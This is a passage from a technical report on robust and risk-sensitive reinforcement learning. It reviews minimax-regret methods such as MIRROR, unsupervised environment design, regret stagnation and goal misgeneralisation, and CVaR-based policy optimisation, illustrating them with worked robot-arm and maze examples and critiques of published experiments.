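where a′ is the effort in the previous period and the sum runs over neighbouring squares. The logistic function turns any number into a probability. A negative β means that patrols deter poachers, and a positive η means that some poachers move next door. The unknown θ_i is the attractiveness of the square, which the planners know only to within an interval. The reward is the total amount of wildlife at the end.

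MIRROR has four parts:

- **The agent oracle** uses DDPG to train a policy against nature's current belief. With the belief fixed, minimising expected regret means maximising expected return, so ordinary reinforcement learning is enough.
- **The nature oracle** has a harder job, because the best possible return also changes with θ. It trains a rival policy together with θ, in the same networks, by gradient ascent on J(rival, θ) − J(π, θ). Training the rival fully after every change in θ would take too long, so the oracle alternates between updating θ, the rival, and both.
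- **The equilibrium solver** finds the mix and the belief for the current table.
- **Parameter perturbation** trains extra policies for slightly altered values of θ. Xu and colleagues added it because a policy trained for one environment sometimes did worse there than a policy trained for another. An extra policy can raise the estimate of J*(θ), and the solver can ignore it if it is bad.

Xu and colleagues tested MIRROR in a simulator based on poaching data from Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda, with 25 to 100 squares. The baselines were a random policy, a policy optimised for the middle of each interval, a maximin method that trains against an adversary, and a version of that method whose adversary maximises regret. Averaged over 30 trials, MIRROR had the lowest maximum regret in every setting. Its advantage grew with the planning horizon because the baselines' regret rose much faster.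 The researchers consider 5 to 15 hours of computing reasonable for a plan that rangers make once a month.

The simulated poachers may respond to patrols much more strongly than real ones. Estimates of β from the park's records ranged from −0.04 to −0.31, while the simulator's default was −5. The estimates use normalised effort, so the two scales may not match exactly. But if the real effect is closer to the estimates, the choice of patrol policy matters less than the experiment suggests.

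The way Xu and colleagues measured regret is a bigger problem. They computed the largest regret from the table of policies and environments they had already found. They used the best policy in the table in place of the optimal one, which makes the regret in each environment too low. Environments outside the table could not count as the worst case, which lowers the largest regret further. MIRROR also chooses its mix to do well in nearly the same table, which includes the baselines, so it was almost bound to beat them. A fairer test would draw new values of θ and train new policies to estimate J* for each one.

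### What MIRROR's guarantee assumes

Xu and colleagues prove that MIRROR reaches a policy within any chosen tolerance of minimax regret after finitely many rounds. The proof assumes that both oracles are exact, but they are not, which is why the paper introduces parameter perturbation. The experiments were also capped at 10 rounds, and the theorem doesn't cover a run that ends before it passes the stopping test.

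Inexact oracles can make that test misleading. Missing the worst environment lowers the upper bound and missing the best response raises the lower bound, so the gap looks smaller than it is. In the pushing example, a local search from θ = 3 against a push of 3 would stay at θ = 3, and the algorithm would stop in round 1 with a reported regret of zero. MIRROR starts each search from a random θ, which would avoid this failure but isn't guaranteed to work in general.

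The proof also assumes that the set of policies is compact because the set of efforts is. The earlier example of striped policies showed that this doesn't follow when states are continuous. The gap looks repairable here because patrols begin from a known state and each snare is either set or not, so a plan for a few months is a finite list of efforts, one for each possible history of snares.

*Restless and Uncertain* (Killian, Xu and colleagues, 2021) applied MIRROR to restless bandits, problems in which a planner with a limited budget must repeatedly choose which of several changing processes to act on, such as which patients to visit. MIRROR failed to learn good policies even on a tiny problem with five processes, each with two possible states, though it was not designed for the discrete actions used in this test.

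Their replacement splits nature's task between two learners, one for the rival policy and one for θ. Each learner's critic takes the other learner's actions as input, so changes in θ no longer appear as unexplained changes in the environment. A separate network for each process keeps the number of outputs manageable. Killian and colleagues report that the new method solves problems orders of magnitude larger.

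### Training on environments with high regret

A list of policies takes a lot of training, and a robot usually needs a single controller. Unsupervised environment design (UED) trains one policy on environments, called levels, selected for their difficulty.

An adversary that minimises the agent's return tends to select levels that no policy can solve, from which the agent learns nothing. Regret is zero in these levels and in levels the agent has mastered, so an adversary that maximises regret should tend to select levels that are hard but solvable.

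Michael Dennis and colleagues introduced this approach in 2020 with a method called PAIRED. It trains three networks: a generator that designs levels, the agent, and a second agent called the antagonist. It estimates regret as the antagonist's return minus the agent's return. The generator and the antagonist learn to increase this difference, and the agent learns to reduce it.

The estimate is only useful if the two agents behave differently. Suppose the agent in the pushing example always pushes 3. If the antagonist also pushes 3, the estimated regret is zero for every θ, although the true regret at θ = −1 is 8. If the antagonist pushes 2, the estimate is highest at θ = −1, where it is 3.5. That is less than half the true regret, but it still leads the generator to the right environment.

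Generators trained this way tend to produce too little variety. According to *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026), methods that select levels instead of designing them have usually done better. Prioritized Level Replay (PLR) draws random levels, estimates the agent's regret in each, and keeps those with the highest estimates in a buffer for further training. A later version, robust PLR, trains only on levels from the buffer. ACCEL also makes small random edits to the levels in the buffer, which lets it build on hard levels it has already found.

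### How regret estimates go wrong

Replay methods have no antagonist, so they estimate regret from the agent's own episodes and its value network, which predicts future returns. Mead and colleagues compare two common estimates with a new one:

- **Positive value loss (PVL)** measures how much better the rest of an episode went than the network predicted, counts negative values as zero, and averages over the steps.
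- **Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC)** takes the highest return ever achieved in the level and subtracts the network's prediction, again averaged over the steps.
- **Maximised negative advantage (MNA)** measures how far the outcome fell below the best value that the network predicted, or the agent achieved, along the way. It is set to zero for levels that the agent has never solved.

Three simple levels show which kinds of level get high estimates. Each consists of one decision that gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. In the "coin toss" level, the agent wins half the time, no policy can do better, and the network correctly predicts 0.5. In the "hidden key" level, a good policy always wins, but the agent wins only 1% of the time. The network predicts 0.8 because the level looks like easier ones. In the "unsolved" level, a good policy always wins, but the agent has never won, and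 the network predicts 0.

| Level | True regret | PVL | MaxMC | MNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Hidden key | 0.99 | 0.002 | 0.2 | 0.79 |
| Unsolved | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(The MNA values give full weight to the actual outcome, whereas the published formula blends several horizons.)

PVL and MaxMC both rank the coin toss first, even though the agent has nothing to learn there. MNA correctly ranks the hidden key above the coin toss, but only because the network's prediction for the hidden key was too high. With accurate predictions, PVL and MNA have the same average in one-decision levels, since outcomes above and below the prediction balance out. None of the three estimates detects the unsolved level, which MNA excludes by design to avoid wasting training on impossible levels.

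Mead and colleagues derive MNA from a quantity that is a lower bound on regret if the network's predictions are exact and the environment is deterministic. With a learned network, the bound can fail. MaxMC suits only tasks that give their reward at the end, so it doesn't suit a walking robot that earns reward at every step.

Mead and colleagues tested the estimates in mazes of 13 by 13 squares. MNA improved both PLR and ACCEL. The improvement was largest when some mazes contained a locked door and the agent had to find a key first. In that test, PLR performed extremely poorly with PVL or MaxMC but was the best of the existing methods with MNA.

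Mead and colleagues' own generator, DEGen, did better still by designing each maze while the agent explored it, which lets the generator learn which of its choices raised the estimated regret. DEGen's lead grew in mazes of 17 by 17 and 21 by 21 squares, but training took about four times as long as with replay. All these experiments used discrete moves, and Mead and colleagues note that linking environment parameters to what the agent sees would be harder in robotics.

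### When the largest regret cannot fall

A policy can be badly trained even when regret is measured exactly. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) illustrates this with T-shaped mazes, where the goal is at the end of one arm but the agent can't see which. A correct turn earns 1 and a wrong turn earns −1, so a random turn earns 0 on average. The best policy for each maze earns 1, which leaves a regret of 1 that no training can remove. The adversary can also choose ordinary mazes, but regret in those is at most 0.9, so it keeps selecting T-mazes and the agent never learns to solve the others.

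Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation. Training has reached minimax regret, but minimax regret barely constrains behaviour outside the worst environments. The clairvoyant benchmark caused a similar problem in linear control, where unavoidable regret in one case distorted the choice of action for the rest.

The same thing can happen with continuous actions. In the handle problem with w = 1/2, even the best policy has a regret of 1/2 when the handle is hidden. Suppose a lamp sometimes lights up to show that the handle is at 0.3, where grabbing it gives a reward of at most 0.4. Doing nothing when the lamp is on then leads to a regret of at most 0.4, which is below 1/2. A robot that does nothing whenever the lamp is on therefore has the same largest regret as one that grabs the handle each time.

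The remedy that Beukman and colleagues propose is called Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret:

1. Find a minimax-regret policy and note which levels the adversary uses against it.
2. Freeze the policy's behaviour in every situation that can arise in those levels.
3. Minimise the largest regret over the remaining levels by changing behaviour in other situations only.
4. Repeat until no levels remain.

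In the lamp example, the first round fixes the coin toss for the hidden handle, and in the second the robot learns to reach for 0.3 when the lamp is on. Beukman and colleagues prove that the overall largest regret stays at its minimum and that the largest regret over the remaining levels never rises from one round to the next. The rule can't improve a level that looks exactly like one from an earlier round, because the agent's behaviour there is already fixed.

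Their algorithm, ReMiDi, approximates this with several buffers of levels. In one experiment, the agent had to pull the correct lever out of 64. On some levels it could see which lever was correct, and on others it had to guess, with the stakes multiplied by 10. Robust PLR trained almost entirely on the guessing levels and failed even when the answer was visible. ReMiDi guessed as well as robust PLR and always pulled the correct lever when it could see it. It also solved more ordinary mazes than robust PLR when the adversary could choose T-mazes or blindfold the agent.

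These experiments were designed to cause stagnation. Beukman and colleagues acknowledge that stagnation had not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks, partly because imperfect regret estimates hide it. If so, better estimates could make it more common.

ReMiDi also requires a way to tell whether a sequence of observations could have come from an earlier level. This was easy to compute in the experiments but would be hard with real sensors. If sensor noise is Gaussian, every reading is possible in every environment, so applying the rule literally would fix the entire policy after the first round. Practical versions would need a threshold or a learned estimate of which level the agent is in.

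Subagent perfect minimax, an earlier refinement of maximin, addresses a related flaw. Suppose an agent may receive a dollar by luck, with unknown probability p, and can then take or leave another dollar. In the worst case, p = 0 and the lucky dollar never comes, so maximin accepts a policy that leaves the second dollar whenever the first arrives. The refinement requires every possible observation to have at least a small probability ε, solves the problem, and then lets ε shrink to zero. For any ε above zero, always taking the second dollar is strictly better.

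Minimax regret already rejects the careless policy in this example, because that policy's regret is p, which can be as high as 1. A minimum probability would also help against stagnation. If the lamp must light up at least occasionally, ignoring it adds to the expected regret, so the agent has a reason to learn what to do.

### Results with continuous actions

Beukman and colleagues also tested four simulated walking robots in Brax, a physics simulator. In some levels, the robot had to walk forward while the environment multiplied each of its continuous actions by an unknown factor. In others, it had to guess a hidden action and received a large reward or penalty. The table shows how well the robots later walked without disturbances, measured by average return over 10 training runs.

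| Training method | Ant | Half-Cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust PLR, exact regret | −50 | −19 | 67 | 126 |
| Adversary that minimises return | −49 | −16 | 86 | 148 |
| ReMiDi | 257 | 321 | 193 | 344 |

Stagnation can occur with continuous actions, and ReMiDi avoided it here. But the comparison included no controller trained on randomly chosen disturbances, so it doesn't show that selecting levels by regret produces better walking than selecting them at random. It also doesn't test robustness, because the final trials had no disturbances.

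Earlier UED research also used BipedalWalker, a simulated two-legged robot with continuous joint torques. Mead and colleagues note that its difficulty rises fairly smoothly from one level to the next. Good results on BipedalWalker are therefore weak evidence that a method can find rare levels that need a completely different strategy, such as the mazes with a locked door.

### A version that provably converges

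Many guarantees for UED apply only if the agent and the adversary reach an equilibrium, and with neural networks on both sides they may never do so. Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, make the adversary simpler. It no longer designs levels, but assigns probabilities y₁, …, y_N to a fixed list of N levels. The problem becomes

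min over π of max over y of Σ y_i · Reg(π, θ_i) + α · H(y),

where H(y) = −Σ y_i ln y_i is the entropy of the probabilities, which is high when they are spread out, and α sets its weight. The entropy term stops the adversary from putting nearly all its probability on one level. It also gives the adversary a single best answer to every policy, which it can find by following the slope. If the adversary learns much faster than the agent, the method provably converges.

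The method converges to a policy where the slope of the objective is close to zero, but this policy may not be the best one. For example, the corridor policy that always turns left could meet this condition with a regret close to 1. Halving the permitted slope can also multiply the bound on the number of steps by up to 16.

Which levels are on the fixed list matters just as much. In the pushing example, a list containing only 1, 2 and 3 leads to a push of 2, whose regret is at most 0.5 on the list but 4.5 at θ = −1.

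The theorem also requires every level and every action to keep a minimum probability. The minimum for levels has much the same effect on stagnation as the minimum ε in subagent perfect minimax. An ordinary Gaussian policy doesn't meet the requirement for actions, since it gives extreme torques almost no probability, but a mixture with a uniform distribution over a bounded range would.

The version that Monette and colleagues tested differs from the theory. It uses a different policy-gradient method, regularly replaces low-scoring levels, and often scores levels by "learnability" instead of regret. When a level has only success or failure, learnability is p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. This is highest when p = 1/2, so the coin toss would get the maximum score.

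Monette and colleagues used three grid-based or game-like benchmarks with discrete actions. In Minigrid, a set of mazes where they could compute regret exactly, training on regret gave the best results on the hardest solvable levels. In XLand-Minigrid, their method clearly outperformed earlier methods only when it used learnability. In Craftax, a survival game, it performed about as well as another method that used the same score.

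### Can regret prevent an agent from learning the wrong goal?

A policy can work well in training while pursuing the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. For example, a mouse trained to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is almost always in the top-left corner may learn to go to that corner instead, and keep doing so when the cheese is elsewhere.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows why ordinary training permits goal misgeneralization. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and the cheese is in the corner in 99% of training mazes, always going to the corner lowers the average return by at most 0.01. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best average return may therefore produce this policy. But its regret can be close to 1 in the remaining mazes, so an adversary that maximises regret would select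 them.

The paper proves that a policy within ε of minimax regret is also within ε of the best return under any later distribution of the same levels. The main condition is that the policy can observe which level it is in. A policy can then have zero regret in every level, so any policy within ε of the minimax regret has a regret of at most ε in every level. The paper assumes finitely many states and actions, but this argument doesn't depend on their number. If some levels look the same, the guarantee weakens by the amount of regret that no policy can avoid.

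Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran their experiments in three kinds of grid maze with discrete moves. In some training levels, the intended goal and the wrong goal called for different behaviour. The researchers varied the share of these levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, then tested each policy on this type of level.

When the cheese was usually in the corner, agents trained on randomly drawn levels learned the wrong goal until about 10% of the levels were informative. With every regret-based method, agents learned the right goal when the share of informative levels was 1%, and with some methods they did so at lower shares. In another task, the cheese usually lay on a dish, and the wrong goal was to reach the dish. There, agents trained on randomly drawn levels already learned the right goal at 1%. ACCEL with exactly calculated regret was robust in all three tasks at every share above zero.

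The third task, Keys and Chests, shows how much depends on that exact calculation. The mouse collects keys to open chests. Most training levels have few keys and many chests, so collecting every key makes sense. In the test levels, keys are plentiful and chests are rare, and the mouse wastes time if it keeps collecting keys.

When ACCEL had to estimate the best return from the highest return seen so far, it did worse than random training. The mouse rarely achieved a high return by chance in levels with few chests, so the estimate of regret there was too low. ACCEL then selected and edited the wrong levels, and its extra flexibility made it do worse than robust PLR.

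Replay cannot select informative levels that never appear in training. ACCEL could still learn the right goal in some tests, but only when its edits could create such levels. A robot's engineers would have to make sure the simulator can produce the situations that distinguish the intended goal from its substitutes.

### Defence against corrupted observations

The same rule can protect an agent whose sensors give wrong readings, whether by accident or through tampering. In regret-based defence, the agent treats every state close to its reading as possible and picks the action whose largest regret over those states is smallest.

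Suppose a scale reading indicates that the robot arm's box needs a torque of 0.5, but the reading may be off by 0.05 in either direction. If the arm applies a torque of 0.5, its regret can be up to 2.5. A torque of about 0.546 reduces the largest regret to 0.19.

In longer tasks, the agent can compare V*(s) − Q*(s, a), the one-step loss from the regret Bellman equation, across all the states it considers possible. If this loss never exceeds 0.19, the total regret over 20 steps is less than 4, even if an attacker alters every reading within the permitted range. This bound holds only if the critic's estimates are accurate. With continuous actions and states, each decision requires a search over both.

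## How are risk measures optimised over continuous actions?

CVaR, the mean of the worst fraction α of outcomes, is simple to apply to one decision, as in the pushing example. In a task with many steps, engineers first have to decide whether "worst" refers to whole episodes or to each step. Static risk applies the measure once, to the total return:

CVaR_α(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …).

Dynamic risk applies it again at every step, to the reward plus the risk-adjusted value of what follows:

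CVaR_α(r₀ + γ CVaR_α(r₁ + γ CVaR_α(r₂ + …))).

### An agent that abandons its own plan

Suppose a robot arm makes two lifts. The first earns 0 or 6 with equal probability. For the second, the arm sets a speed a between 0 and 1, then earns 6a if the grip holds or loses 4a if it slips, again with equal probability. There is no discounting, and α = 0.5, so CVaR is the mean of the worse half of the outcomes.

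| Speed after earning 0 | Speed after earning 6 | Mean return | Static CVaR | Dynamic CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | −1 | −4 |
| 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 1 | −4 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 3.6 | 0.6 | −2.4 |
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Before the first lift, the best plan under static CVaR is to go at full speed after earning 0 and to stay still after earning 6. But if the first lift earns 0 and the agent then applies CVaR at the same level to what remains, the worse half of the outcomes is a loss of 4a, so it stays still. It abandons its plan even though the risk measure is the same and nothing unexpected has happened. This conflict is called time inconsistency. An agent that always reconsiders in this way gets a static CVaR of 0 instead of 1.

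Dynamic CVaR avoids the conflict because it evaluates the second lift the same way before and after the first. Under this measure, staying still is optimal from the start. Dynamic CVaR also has a Bellman equation, Q*(s, a) = CVaR_α(r + γ max_a′ Q*(s′, a′)), so the best policy depends only on the current state.

However, its pessimism compounds with each step. In its dual form, CVaR is the worst mean that nature can produce by reweighting outcomes, multiplying each probability by at most 1/α. Static risk applies this limit to whole episodes, so at α = 0.5 nature can at most double the probability of any episode. Dynamic risk applies it at every step, so nature can double probabilities repeatedly. In the second row of the table, it makes both the poor first lift and the slip certain, although their joint probability was 1/4. Over ten steps, it could multiply the probability of an episode by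 1,024. Dynamic CVaR is therefore a form of maximin with rectangular uncertainty, where nature chooses again at each step.

Many algorithms instead learn the distribution of the remaining return and pick the action with the best CVaR in each state, as the arm did when it abandoned its plan. Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures*, call this iterative risk and point out that it does not necessarily optimise either static or dynamic risk.

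### Adding a running budget to the state

The usual fix for static CVaR takes Rockafellar and Uryasev's 2000 formula, used in the pushing example, and replaces the one-step reward with the total return G. CVaR is then the maximum of c − E[max(c − G, 0)]/α over a target c. For a given c, the best policy minimises E[max(c − G, 0)], the average amount by which the return falls below c. The best action can depend on how much the agent has already earned, so Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott added the rewards collected so far to the state in 2011. An outer search then finds the best c.

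In the example, the best target is 6. After earning 0, the arm still needs 6, and its expected shortfall is 6 − a, so it should move at full speed. After earning 6, it needs nothing more, and its expected shortfall is 2a, so it should stay still. An agent that replans halfway with this budget chooses the same actions it originally planned. A policy that doesn't depend on the budget has to use one speed in both cases, and the best it can do is 0.6.

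With discounting, the agent must also track the current discount factor, because a reward of 1 counts for less toward the budget later in the episode. Training is also harder because the shortfall is known only at the end of the episode.

Moghimi and Ku say that a key feature of static risk is that an agent becomes more cautious after good luck, to protect its gains. But static CVaR may also make an agent less cautious after bad luck, which could surprise engineers who expect a cautious machine to slow down after a mishap. In the example, the arm takes its biggest gamble when it is already behind, and its worst total falls from 0 to −4. A smaller α would prevent this here (at α = 0.25, the arm stays still after a bad first lift).

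### The CVaR policy gradient

The same formula gives a training rule for a neural network policy with weights φ. When φ changes, the best target c* moves as well, but at the maximum a small change in c has no first-order effect on the value. This is the envelope theorem, and it means that we can hold c* fixed while differentiating. The standard policy-gradient identity then gives

∇_φ CVaR_α(G) = (1/α) · E[ min(G − c*, 0) · Σ_t ∇_φ log π_φ(a_t | s_t) ].

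In practice, the algorithm runs N episodes, estimates c* as the return below which the worst fraction α of episodes fall, and averages the formula over the episodes. Continuous actions cause no special difficulty because the formula uses only the gradient of log π_φ with respect to φ, evaluated at the actions the agent took.

The main drawback is wasted data. The factor min(G − c*, 0) is zero for every episode above the cut-off, so only αN episodes contribute on average. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) calls this number the effective sample size. With 1,000 episodes and α = 0.05, it is 50. If the bad episodes vary about as much as the rest, the estimate is about 4.5 times as noisy as one that uses all 1,000.

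The discarded episodes are also the best ones. Early in training, some of them went well because the agent happened to try a good action, and the agent learns nothing from that success. Ido Greenberg and colleagues named this "blindness to success" in 2022. The gradient also vanishes if the worst 5% of episodes all end with the same return, because then G = c* in each of them and every term is zero, however bad that return is.

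*Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) keeps all the episodes but counts any return above a cap C as C. The paper proves that maximising the mean capped return also maximises CVaR if C equals the cut-off return of the best CVaR policy. In the two-lift example that cap is 6. With a cap of 0, the arm would never use any speed after a bad first lift, and with a cap of 12 it would maximise the ordinary mean. Nobody knows the right cap in advance, so the algorithm updates its cap gradually from observed returns.

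Mead and colleagues tested this in a maze where the shortest path passes a guard, who is present 20% of the time and imposes an average penalty of 32. The agent's position is continuous, but it chooses among four discrete moves. With α = 0.05, all six training runs with return capping learned to take the long route, while none of the six runs with the plain CVaR gradient reached the goal. A stronger version of the plain method, based on PPO, learned the long route in two runs, took the risky route in one, and failed in three. Return capping was sensitive to the minimum cap, however. In the mazes, setting this minimum to the theoretically correct value worked less well than setting it lower. Mead and colleagues suggest that a high cap draws the policy towards the short route before the agent has discovered the long one.

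*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) adds quantile gradients to the plain CVaR gradient. CVaR is the average of the return's quantiles below level α, and each quantile has a Bellman equation that lets the algorithm learn from every episode. The algorithm can gradually remove the quantile gradients later.

One of its tests, InvertedPendulum, has continuous actions. A cart balances a pole for up to 300 steps and earns 1 per step. Luo and Delage added noise with a standard deviation of 10 to every reward earned to the right of x = 0.01. Full-length episodes spent entirely on that side would still return 300 on average, but the worst 20% would average only about 58. Each update used 20 episodes, so at α = 0.2 the plain gradient learned from about four of them. Over ten training runs, the plain gradient avoided the noise well but learned slowly. Return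 capping earned high returns but didn't consistently avoid the noise. The new method did well on both returns and noise avoidance.

The test is easier than it looks, because the noise has a mean of zero and the cart loses no expected return by staying on the left. Mead and colleagues had criticised an earlier lunar-lander benchmark for the same reason, and added a bonus of 70 for landing on the noisy side so that avoiding the noise meant giving up reward. The pendulum results show that an algorithm can detect variance, but they give little evidence of how well it trades risk against return.

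### Distributional critics

A distributional critic predicts the whole distribution of an action's return, rather than only the mean as an ordinary critic does. It usually represents the distribution as a list of quantiles, each trained by quantile regression. For example, the predicted 10% quantile moves up by a small step whenever a target is above it, and down by a step nine times as large whenever a target is below it. It stops drifting when 10% of the targets fall below it. Each target is computed from a single transition, as the reward r plus the discounted quantiles at the next state, so the critic can reuse old data and learns from successful episodes too.

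The actor can then follow the slope of the tail. Moghimi and Ku replace DDPG's direction for the action, ∇_a Q(s, a), with

E[ w · ∇_a G(s, a) ],

where G(s, a) runs over the predicted returns and w is a weight. For CVaR, w is 1/α if the rewards so far plus the discounted remaining return fall below the cut-off for the whole episode, and 0 otherwise. The running budget thus decides which part of the distribution the actor tries to improve. Other weights give other measures, such as a mixture of CVaR and the mean, which keeps some interest in good outcomes. The algorithm alternates between improving the policy for fixed weights and recomputing the weights from the return distribution at the start of the episode.

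Moghimi and Ku prove that this converges when the numbers of states and actions are finite. In one of their tests with continuous actions, a simulated trading task, the agent decides how much to buy or sell of an asset whose price tends to return to 1. The agent pays a small cost on each trade and a penalty for anything it holds at the end. They compared their static-risk method with an iterative-risk algorithm at α = 0.2, using 10,000 simulated episodes and five training runs. The two had similar average returns in the worst 20% of episodes, but the static method had a higher mean return. In a second comparison they changed only the type of risk, using a measure that weights bad outcomes exponentially. The iterative version was again more conservative and earned less on average at higher risk levels. The trading task is better evidence than the pendulum because holding the asset has both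 a risk and a reward.

A distributional critic shares information between states, but tail data is still scarce. Its estimate of the worst 5% of returns depends on events that rarely appear in the training data, and the actor will exploit any error in that estimate.

### Dynamic risk with an actor and a critic

Dynamic CVaR has a simpler Bellman equation, but its exact policy gradient requires episodes drawn from nature's reweighted transitions, which are hard to compute. *Actor-Critic Algorithm for Dynamic Expectile and CVaR* (Luo and Delage, 2026) removes that requirement by training the actor to increase a risk-adjusted Q(s, a) in states drawn from ordinary experience. Luo and Delage prove that this still reaches the best policy if states and actions are finite, every state keeps some weight, and the critic is exact. For continuous actions, they show only that the update reduces to DDPG's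 as the spread of the policy's bell curve shrinks to zero.

The method applies its risk measure to the environment's randomness but averages over the policy's own randomness. Otherwise, the risk measure would discourage the agent from exploring by adding noise to its torques.

The paper uses two risk measures, the expectile and CVaR. The expectile is the number that minimises a squared error in which outcomes below it count for more than outcomes above it. A critic can learn it almost as easily as a mean. CVaR needs a second network for the cut-off, so three networks have to learn at different speeds, and the paper reports that this made tuning harder. On InvertedPendulum, both versions kept the cart out of the noisy region more than a risk-neutral agent did. An earlier expectile method based on PPO failed to learn a reasonable policy in the same number of steps.

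For the pendulum, Luo and Delage used CVaR with α = 0.9, which is much more cautious than it looks because the risk aversion compounds at every step. They clipped the noise at ±20, so a step on the noisy side has a mean reward of 1 and a CVaR of about −0.86. Over 300 such steps without discounting, the dynamic value is about −257, whereas the static CVaR at the same α is about 268. If the cart can't get back from the noisy side, dropping the pole to end the episode might even have a higher dynamic value than continuing. With neural networks, performance dropped when α was too small. Luo and Delage suggest that this may be due to uncertainty during learning, which could make a strongly risk-averse agent explore too little. Compounding probably contributes, and it also makes α hard to interpret, since the same value implies a different degree of caution in a task with more steps.

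### Exponential utility and H-infinity control

The entropic criterion, −(1/λ) ln E[exp(−λG)], avoids time inconsistency without a running budget. The exponential of a sum is a product, so without discounting, the rewards already collected become a common factor that doesn't affect the choice. In the two-lift example with λ = 0.1, the best speed is about 0.41 whether the first lift earned 0 or 6. With discounting, the policy must depend on time, because a given λ implies less and less aversion to later risks.

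In linear systems with quadratic costs, this criterion connects average-cost control to worst-case control. David Jacobson solved the exponential version of the problem in 1973, and Keith Glover and John Doyle described its relation to H-infinity control in 1988. The link follows from the criterion's dual form, which for a cost C is the worst mean cost after a Kullback–Leibler penalty. If the disturbances are independent Gaussian noise with variance 1, the part of nature's reweighting that affects the controller is a shift in their mean. A shift by the sequence w has a penalty of ‖w‖²/(2λ), so the controller solves

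min over u of max over w of C(u, w) − ‖w‖²/(2λ).

H-infinity designers solve the same game when they try to keep the cost below 1/(2λ) per unit of disturbance energy. In the infinite random walk from the section on exact solutions, a λ close to 0 gives the H2 feedback, u = −0.618x. At λ = 0.1 the feedback is −0.72x, and as λ approaches 1/4 it approaches −x, the H-infinity controller. Above 1/4, the criterion becomes infinite for every controller once the horizon is long enough, because no controller can keep the cost below 2 per unit of disturbance energy.

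For nonlinear systems, *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* (2026) trains neural networks on the exponential criterion. The experiments used three simulated robots with continuous actions (Swimmer, HalfCheetah and Ant) on tracks with some risky regions. The trained robots rarely entered these regions, and their average returns were comparable to those of three other risk-averse methods. Luo and Delage left HalfCheetah and Ant out of their quantile-gradient tests because they had seen policies earn high returns while wandering near the starting point. This makes it hard to tell caution from a failure to walk, so low visiting rates on those two robots are weaker evidence of caution than they first appear.

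### An adversary that alters the action

All the methods so far take the randomness as given by the simulator. In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019) instead train the agent against an adversary that interferes with its actions. The designer chooses only the adversary's share, here β, and there are two variants:

- In the probabilistic variant, the adversary's action ā replaces the agent's action a with probability β. This resembles an occasional hard push.
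- In the noisy variant, the machine always carries out the blend (1 − β)a + βā. This resembles a constant force, such as extra weight.

The two variants lead to different actions in the box example. Suppose the box is known to need a torque of 0.5, and β = 0.2. In the noisy variant, the adversary can shift the torque by up to 0.2 either way, and the best response is to aim for about 0.685. That is also the minimax-regret torque when the box's requirement is unknown and lies between 0.3 and 0.7. In the probabilistic variant, the best torque is still 0.5, because the agent's choice matters only when the adversary doesn't take over. This kind of adversary affects behaviour only over several steps, where the agent learns to avoid states in which a push would do harm.

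The same separation makes the probabilistic variant easier to solve. Tessler and colleagues prove that this variant always has an optimal deterministic policy and is a special case of maximin with rectangular uncertainty. The noisy variant sometimes requires a stochastic policy, because an adversary who can predict the action can choose the most damaging blend.

Both variants build on DDPG, with a second actor as the adversary, and were tested on robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator. The settings were tuned on Hopper, a one-legged robot, with five training runs per setting and 100 test episodes per run, then used on the other tasks with β = 0.1. The tests changed the robots' masses to values not used in training and replaced some actions with random ones. Both variants beat plain DDPG in most tasks, even without any disturbance. On Hopper, the probabilistic variant worked best with β between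 0.1 and 0.15, while the noisy variant showed no clear pattern as β changed.

On InvertedPendulum, the probabilistic variant did worse than plain DDPG. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the settings transferred poorly or that the adversary was too strong for the agent to learn to balance. They also found that giving the adversary more training steps than the agent reduced performance, although in theory the order of optimisation shouldn't matter for the probabilistic variant. Since 2019, researchers have largely moved from DDPG to improved versions such as TD3. Moghimi and Ku use TD3, as does the exponential actor-critic. Some of the gain without disturbances may therefore reflect a weak baseline.

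### Risk aversion in the wrong environment

An agent that maximises CVaR in one simulator is cautious only about the randomness in that simulator. If engineers train the robot arm on a box that always needs a torque of 0.5, the return of each torque is certain, so its CVaR equals its mean at every α. The arm applies 0.5 even at α = 0.01, and the heaviest box still results in a loss of 10, as with the best-guess controller. Lowering α cannot help because all the uncertainty is epistemic. An action adversary helps only to the extent that altered actions resemble the real errors in the model. They resemble the effect of extra weight, but may not resemble that of a sensor delay.

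One remedy is to include θ in the calculation. *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions* (2025) draws many values of θ from the current belief, estimates the policy's expected cost under each, and follows the gradient of the CVaR of those costs. Using expected costs averages out the luck within each environment. Rigter instead takes the CVaR of the total return when both θ and the luck are random, so one number covers both kinds of uncertainty. His policy also updates its belief as it acts, and his method uses tree search to plan for those updates. This planning takes a lot of computation, and he developed it for problems with small, finite sets of states and actions.

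The belief at the beginning of the report put 98% of the probability on the lighter half of the range. Under that belief, maximising the mean return gave a torque of about 0.50 and a cost of about 10 for the heaviest box. Maximising CVaR over θ at α = 0.1 raises the torque to about 0.65 and reduces that cost to 2.6. At α = 0.02, the torque is about 0.68 and the cost is 1.1. CVaR thus makes the arm much less dependent on the exact figure of 98%. But if the belief gives the heavier half no probability, no value of α will prepare the arm for it, since multiplying zero by 1/α still gives zero.

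## How can an agent be cautious about a reward function it has learned?

When an agent learns its reward function from examples, the unknown θ is the reward function. Many reward functions fit the same examples and differ only in situations the examples leave out. If nobody can write down the range of possibilities, the agent has to form its belief over reward functions from the data.

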